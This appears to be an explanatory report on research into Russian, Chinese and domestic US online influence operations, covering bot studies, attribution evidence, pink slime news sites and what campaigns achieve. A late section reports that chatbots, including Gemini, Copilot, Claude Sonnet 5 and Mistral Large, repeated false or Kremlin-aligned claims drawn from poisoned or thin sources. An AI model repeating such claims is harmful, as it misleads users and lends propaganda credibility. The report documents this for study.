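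NATO StratCom COE found little sign of a Russian build-up on Twitter before the invasion. It tracked messages about NATO, Poland and the Baltic states from August 2021 to February 20, 2022. Eighty percent of the most popular Russian-language tweets criticised the Kremlin. Activity was higher on VKontakte, a Russian social network, where the number of messages rose by half to 86,000. The centre offered three possible explanations: the Kremlin's message was easier to mock than to rally behind, Twitter had reduced the reach of pro-Kremlin accounts, and propagandists cared more about audiences at home. Russian-language tweets about "genocide" in the Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine, jumped in mid-February because of a remark by Vladimir Putin at a press conference, not because of bots.

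The centre described official Russian communication about the war as "panic and improvisation, not careful planning", which is hard to reconcile with Kloo's conclusion. The two data sets overlap by less than two weeks and cover different subjects, so both conclusions could be correct for their own data. Kloo and the centre agree that Twitter alone gives a poor picture, and the centre reports that Russian propagandists coordinated their wartime messages through Telegram. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) identified 3,634 automated accounts posting pro-Russian propaganda in Telegram channels used by residents of occupied Ukraine. Carley's latest work on the war, *Dynamics of Russian anti-war discourse on X (Twitter)* (Alieva and Carley, 2026), examines Russian speakers who opposed the invasion and the part that bots played in that conversation.

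### The biolabs claim

Russia justified the war partly by claiming that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories are real and receive American money, but they monitor and control disease, and there is no evidence of weapons work. In *Investigating the Spread of Russian Disinformation about Biolabs in Ukraine on Twitter*, Alieva, Ng and Carley (2022) used network analysis to trace the claim. The group later wrote that the claim had spread through conservative, alt-right and anti-vaccine communities.

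It is less clear whether the Russian state started this wave. According to The Conversation's *Ukraine biolabs*, the story began on Gab, a social network with few content rules, and a fringe account devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory brought it to Twitter. The Russian and Chinese foreign ministries took it up when it was already spreading, and it then reached Tucker Carlson's program on Fox News. People trying to debunk the claim also helped spread it.

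The biolabs story is much older. DFRLab's *Ukrainian biolabs* (2025) found that it had almost disappeared by 2013, then returned in 2016, 2020 and 2022, and again on X and Telegram in late 2024. Someone on Gab could therefore have picked up old propaganda without any contact with Russia.

The laboratory story resurfaced again in June 2026, as The Insider's *Kremlin bots respond with disinfo* describes. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, declassified material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The funding had never been secret. Within days, the Kremlin-linked network Matryoshka published at least six fake videos on the subject, some with Deutsche Welle and Politico branding.

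### China's messaging about Taiwan

Carley's group has studied Chinese campaigns largely through accounts whose owners are publicly known. It examined Chinese diplomatic messaging on Twitter around two events that angered Beijing: the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the April 2023 trip to the United States by Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. The messaging was highly centralised, with a small set of state-affiliated accounts consistently posting the most and receiving the most retweets.

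The accounts used "neutralize" against Taiwan, attacking particular officials who favour independence, and "dismiss" more broadly against the United States, belittling its leaders, domestic affairs and foreign policy. The difference makes sense if Beijing aimed to defend its position that Taiwan is part of China, because individual Taiwanese politicians challenge it directly.

In *How China Uses Social Media in Grey Zone Operations toward Taiwan*, Jacobs, Uyheng and Carley compared state-sponsored tweets with China's military activity. Grey zone operations are hostile acts that stop short of armed conflict. The researchers sorted the tweets into topics and tested statistically whether messaging and military operations were related. They found that China coordinates and amplifies its messaging around strategically important military campaigns, and suggested that this combination "may indicate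 an escalation in conflict". Caution is warranted because any government's media will discuss a large military exercise while it is happening. The messages would be useful as a warning only if they changed before the aircraft and ships moved.

Covert activity is harder to attribute to Beijing. *Tracking China's cross-strait bot networks against Taiwan* (2023), another study by the group, examines bots that repeated messages against Taiwan after Pelosi's visit. It describes four communities of bots and traces the steps by which one of them amplified a message. The bots shared links across several platforms and got around YouTube's suspensions. Their connections with one another may also have made them harder for a detector to identify as bots. Their stories and intended audience seem to have changed after irregularities in the accounts' activity. The title attributes the network to China,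 but the abstract calls it "unattributed", which is the safer description.

None of this work establishes that the messaging changed opinion in Taiwan. *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), cites a telephone survey by the Taiwanese research organisation Doublethink Lab that found a correlation between people's political beliefs and where they got their information. FPRI acknowledges that a change in sentiment is difficult to prove. People who already dislike Taiwan's governing party may choose channels that criticise it, which would produce the same correlation.

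### What ties an account to a state

The studies of Ukraine and Taiwan rely on three kinds of evidence to connect accounts with governments: open affiliation, shared stance and shared behavior.

Open affiliation is the most secure evidence that an account is linked to a state. An embassy's account speaks for its government, and no bot score is needed to establish this. Jacobs (2023), in *Characterizing China's Information Campaigns*, a thesis proposal for a committee that Carley chairs, lists about 350 accounts belonging to the Chinese government or its media. But such accounts show only what a state is willing to say openly, and knowing who owns them doesn't identify who runs the accounts that retweet them.

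Stance is the weakest evidence of state ties, as the group's work on claims about Nazis in Ukraine shows. In a year of English-language tweets, one of the five largest communities included Russia's foreign ministry, its embassies and RT. Two larger communities consisted of alt-right activists, bloggers, conspiracy theorists and trolls, who attacked Ukraine over corruption, the cost of Western aid and the business dealings of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. Sorting by stance could easily put all three communities on the Russian side, but there is evidence of state ties only for the first.

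Behavior that accounts share is more useful as evidence when it is more specific. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, OSoMe (2022), reported a spike in new Twitter accounts around the date of the invasion, along with networks posting suspiciously similar content. The spike alone is weak evidence of coordination, since many people join a platform to follow a war. Similar posts are better evidence, but they don't identify who coordinated them. The signs FPRI lists for spotting Chinese bots also vary in specificity. Synchronized posting could come from anywhere, while phrases peculiar to mainland China help narrow down who wrote the text.

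ProPublica's *Infamous Russian Troll Farm Appears to Be Source of Anti-Ukraine Propaganda*, published in March 2022, combined several such clues. Working with researchers at Clemson University, its reporters found accounts that posted the same material during the IRA's working hours and posted less at weekends and on Russian holidays. A scattered group of sympathisers is unlikely to follow a Russian work schedule. This evidence is considerably stronger than anything in Kloo's study, but weaker than payroll records or internet addresses would be.

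Commercial operators also make campaigns harder to attribute. NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement and then watched what else the supplier's accounts were doing. A single account had interacted with the pages of an Italian politician, a Ukrainian politician and a Belarusian party, and accounts often supported rival candidates at the same time. In such cases, shared behavior identifies the supplier but not the customer. Jacobs notes that China has hired private companies for Twitter campaigns, so the same problem could arise there.

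Jacobs writes that attribution is often "not feasible with the data available to researchers" because platforms hold the technical records. The proposal therefore includes both verified and suspected campaigns. The suspected ones include 64,774 tweets about exiled critics of Beijing. Based on news reports, Jacobs calls these tweets likely Chinese covert operations.

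## US election disinformation and its effects, 2020 to 2026

*Social influence campaigns in the cyber information environment* (Carley, 2020), an essay on the 2020 US presidential election written for a workshop on the subject, names two broad kinds of operator, lone wolves and large propaganda machines. Carley was sure that someone was orchestrating the online debate but wrote that nobody yet knew who.

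### Carley's account of the 2020 election

Her main example is the "reopen America" movement against lockdowns, the subject of her disputed bot counts that May. Operators placed bots and trolls (people who post to provoke) in the groups on each side, and a burst of new accounts in late April made both groups look larger. Bots connected supporters of reopening with one another and attacked Democratic leaders in Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Supporters received alarming stories, for example about empty hospitals, while opponents received distracting arguments. According to Carley, the supporters ended up better connected and shared more hashtags, while the opponents grew in number but became disorganised.

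This claim concerns effects as well as tactics, and the essay has no data or comparison to support it. Supporters of reopening had one simple demand, which could have made them look better organised than their opponents even without bots.

Messages about postal voting and voter fraud increased throughout October. Carley estimated that bots made up about a third of the users in the discussion and were active on both sides. Many tweets implied a false claim about fraud without stating it, and Carley was unsure whether any policy should stop such tweets. Abusive posts spiked on October 30, and she thought they were meant to "prime people for a fight". About three weeks after the essay appeared, a crowd stormed the US Capitol. The attack fits her warning, but it does not show that the accounts she tracked influenced anyone in the crowd.

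Carley's recommendations mostly concern research. She wanted researchers to coordinate more, make their work useful to policymakers and build a scientific advisory system for online information. She also wanted organisations to maintain social cybersecurity teams. She was less definite about platforms. The number of posts supporting QAnon fell after Twitter acted against them, but Carley asked whether this was "just a correlation" and said many of the people involved seemed to have gone underground. Her account of the reopening protests needed the same caution about cause and effect.

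### Pink slime sites on Facebook

Christine Sowa Lepird studied Russian activity on Reddit with Carley in 2020 and later wrote her thesis, *Digital Pink Slime* (Lepird, 2024), under Carley's supervision. Pink slime sites are partisan websites that present themselves as local news outlets. The American networks that the group studies are domestic operations. The largest, Metric Media, runs almost 1,000 sites, has no apparent foreign ties and gets money from candidates and political action committees. In *Local News Hijacking*, Sowa Lepird and Carley (2025) reviewed seven other cases from 2007 to 2024 and found that operators had revived the names of defunct local newspapers.

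For *Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook*, Lepird, Ng and Carley (2025) collected public Facebook posts from 2019 to August 2024 that linked to known pink slime sites. About 1.1 million were on pages, mostly the sites' own, so the researchers treat them as free marketing. Another 43,357 were in groups, such as local party clubs, and the researchers suggest that people shared these links on their own initiative. They also collected 14,581 advertisements from Facebook's public ad library. Three organisations had bought them: Metric Media, which leans right, and Courier and American Independent, which lean left.

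| Election year | Courier | Metric Media | American Independent | Total spending | Times ads were shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $910,000 | $209,000 | none | $1.12 million | 106 million |
| 2022 | none | $400,000 | $332,000 | $732,000 | 44 million |
| 2024 | $6.91 million | $977,000 | $65,000 | $7.95 million | 328 million |

Total spending rose sevenfold between 2020 and 2024, while the number of times the ads were shown only tripled. Courier accounted for 87 percent of the 2024 spending. Without Courier, spending still rose about fivefold, from $209,000 to $1.04 million. Lepird and colleagues write in their discussion that Courier seems to have stopped advertising after 2020, which overlooks its 2024 spending. They also predict that American Independent will keep spending heavily, although it had just cut its budget by more than four-fifths.

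Metric Media accounted for most of the fall in page posts. Page posts from its sites fell from 392,849 in 2020 to 213,249 in 2022 and 4,735 in the first eight months of 2024. The researchers infer that the company decided to pay for attention instead of posting for free.

In both 2022 and 2024, advertisers spent more in states with a narrower presidential margin in 2020 (r = -0.52). None of the seven other state characteristics tested, including economic output and education, had a statistically significant link with spending. Advertisers also reused the same message with local details. One set of ads about inflation under President Biden gave Arizona's rate in one version and Michigan's in another.

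### Did the advertising drive the group posts?

Lepird and colleagues write in their abstract that the increase in advertising "influences an increase in Facebook group posts". Their evidence is a chart comparing the money spent promoting each site with how often it appeared in groups. Spending accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in group posts (R² = 0.35), which the researchers call a weak correlation.

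The chart cannot show whether the advertising or the sharing came first. A site that partisans already liked could attract both more shares and more advertising money. Advertising also does not easily explain two cases in the paper's figures. The researchers found no ads bought by Star, a right-leaning network, yet its sites received half of all the group posts. Links to American Independent's sites spread most in 2020, two years before it bought its first ad. A better test would track group posts in the weeks before and after each ad purchase, and compare them with posts about similar sites that had not advertised.

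### Pink slime in the 2024 and 2026 elections

In March 2024, eight months before the presidential election, Lepird and Carley (2024) published a guide to spotting pink slime sites. The signs included stories without named reporters, recycled headlines and an "About" page that listed no local owners. They also warned that pink slime organisations were spending millions to get into people's newsfeeds.

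Carnegie Mellon publicised the Facebook research on October 27, 2026, a week before the midterm elections. Williams (2026) reports in *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* that AI improvements make it harder to tell manufactured articles from human-written ones. Metric Media's Scranton Reporter ran many articles about a Republican congressman's work on federal grants and roundtables but did not cover the race as a whole. Carley said that such sites mix local material, such as sports scores, with national stories made to look local. She saw "a potential for a disproportionate effect on people's attitudes and beliefs" because people tend to prefer local newspapers.

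Democrats used similar sites in 2026. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove "pink slime" news is bipartisan*, Democratic funders spent more than a million dollars on ads for one site run by NorthStar Civic Media, whose founder had worked on Democratic campaigns.

Researchers disagree about how slanted pink slime sites are. The Reynolds Journalism Institute describes an analysis of nearly 8 million articles, covering 11 states so far, whose results contradict earlier findings of a conservative slant. The Facebook study also found some less partisan material between elections, including an ad about a court ruling on turnpike tolls. Such ads may help a site look trustworthy before it returns to politics, as Lepird and colleagues suggest, or they may just be cheap filler.

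### From accounts to websites

In a 2020 essay, Carley called for extending BEND, her group's list of sixteen maneuvers, to more platforms. In September 2025, the group applied it to links between websites in *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs*. Search engines rank a site partly by the sites that link to it, so an operator can make propaganda more prominent by building or buying links.

The researchers wrote formulas for the eight community maneuvers. Three of them work as follows:

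- **Back** is the number of links from a site to others in its group, divided by one plus its links to all the sites under study.
- **Boost** is roughly the share of a site's incoming links that come from websites that also link to another member of its group.
- **Negate** is high when a site's incoming links come from websites with little authority, as rated by a commercial search tool.

They first tested the formulas on 20 sites belonging to European think tanks, conservative American think tanks and Kremlin-aligned "pseudo think tanks". Their older software had given every site a score of zero for "back", even though many linked to sites in their own group. It had also given the two highest scores for "bridge" (connecting groups) to sites with no links outside their group. The new formulas corrected both errors.

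The differences between groups were modest. About 3,400 websites linked to at least two pseudo think tanks, 3,300 to at least two in the European group, and 2,800 to at least two in the American group. The pseudo think tanks also had the highest average "negate" score, at 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the American group and 0.57 for the European group.

That last result is hard to interpret. The "negate" score is meant to detect attacks, such as a rival buying low-quality links to damage a site's ranking, but low-quality links intended to promote a site would also raise the score. Earlier research had found what may be such links, on websites that seemed to exist only to link to the pseudo think tanks.

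The second test used the Pravda network, 193 websites that publish pro-Kremlin material. The researchers kept the 99 that linked to one another and used an algorithm to divide them into groups. One group had an average "back" score of 0.98, meaning that its members linked almost entirely to one another. But the algorithm groups closely linked sites together, so high scores are partly a result of the method. Neither test measured whether the links improved the sites' search rankings or brought them readers.

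### A fake video and the chatbots

Propaganda can also reach people through AI chatbots. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. The video drew more than 850,000 viewers in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next morning, Google's AI Overview and Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. Some of the sources AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation.

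The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had spread a similar story in 2024 about Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the operation has been linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It is believed to include former employees of the IRA.

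An analyst could use BotHunter and ORA to study the accounts that shared the video, but a private chatbot answer produces no retweets or replies to map. The webgraph method is more useful for studying chatbot answers because it examines websites that chatbots may draw on, though it cannot show which answers users received.

In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The questions were about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, so the error rate for ordinary questions could be much lower. Domestic operators can benefit too. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on material from sites of unknown origin that targeted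 key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting those sites.

### Reach, attention, belief and votes

Carley's group can estimate a campaign's reach from ad data and measure attention from posts, links and shares. People reached by a campaign may not pay attention to it, and those who do may not change their beliefs or votes. The group's tools do not measure beliefs or votes, which would require evidence about the people who saw the messages, such as surveys, experiments or voting records.

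*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used unusually good data from Meta to study 49 networks that had misled people about who was behind them. Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15 percent of active American adults on the platform. Meta classed 13 of the networks as efforts to manipulate public debate, five of them from Russia, and the other 36 as money-making operations. Three networks accounted for more than 70 percent of the people reached, and two of those three appeared to be using politics to make money.

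Most people's exposure was small. Among study participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of their political content on Facebook, and 3 percent at the 99th percentile. The figures leave out networks that Meta never caught, and Meta supplied all the attributions. Still, Appel and colleagues had records of what users saw, which outside researchers such as Carley's group usually lack. They also found that unaffiliated users did much to spread the three largest networks' posts by resharing them, which a bot count would miss.

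**Attention.** *State-sponsored agenda setting*, a Clemson University study, measured what happened after Storm-1516 introduced false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. One claimed that she had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. They could therefore track each of 11 stories by counting posts that contained its distinctive words.

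In the first week, an average of 7.5 percent of posts about Zelenskyy on X contained those words, falling to 1 percent in the second week. Posts associating him with corruption rose from 10 percent to about 17 percent of the discussion. That increase roughly matches the false stories' share of posts, so the campaign may have added little talk of corruption beyond the stories themselves. The researchers also tracked Google searches and judged the overall impact substantial.

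The study is better evidence of an effect than anything in the group's election work, because it compares the conversation before and after a known event. But people who mocked or debunked the Cartier story would also have used the word "Cartier". The 11 stories were well documented, so they may have spread further than Storm-1516's typical efforts. Linvill argued that changing the subject can be as powerful as changing minds, partly because politicians may mistake online talk for public opinion.

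An audience study of local partisan sites, published by Columbia Journalism Review, gives some support to Carley's concern. Most participants ended up with a poor opinion of the sites, and a majority rated them untrustworthy, but a very narrow majority thought the coverage was fair and balanced. Only about a dozen people noticed a conservative bias at first, though roughly a third had noticed it by the end. Readers can evidently miss a site's slant even when they dislike the site, but the results do not show that reading it changed their political beliefs.

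Researchers who studied Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign found little evidence that it meaningfully influenced attitudes or voting, according to a summary by the consultancy Istari. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most people exposed were Republicans already likely to support their party's candidate. The researchers cautioned that foreign campaigns could still do harm by weakening trust in elections.

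Political advertising can sometimes affect turnout. Lepird and colleagues cite an experiment by Katherine Haenschen, who ran Facebook ads in Texas during the 2018 midterms. Only one set of ads, about abortion rights and women's healthcare in a competitive district, significantly increased turnout. One positive result among several could be due to chance, but Haenschen measured whether people voted, while Lepird and colleagues had only the ads and the posts.
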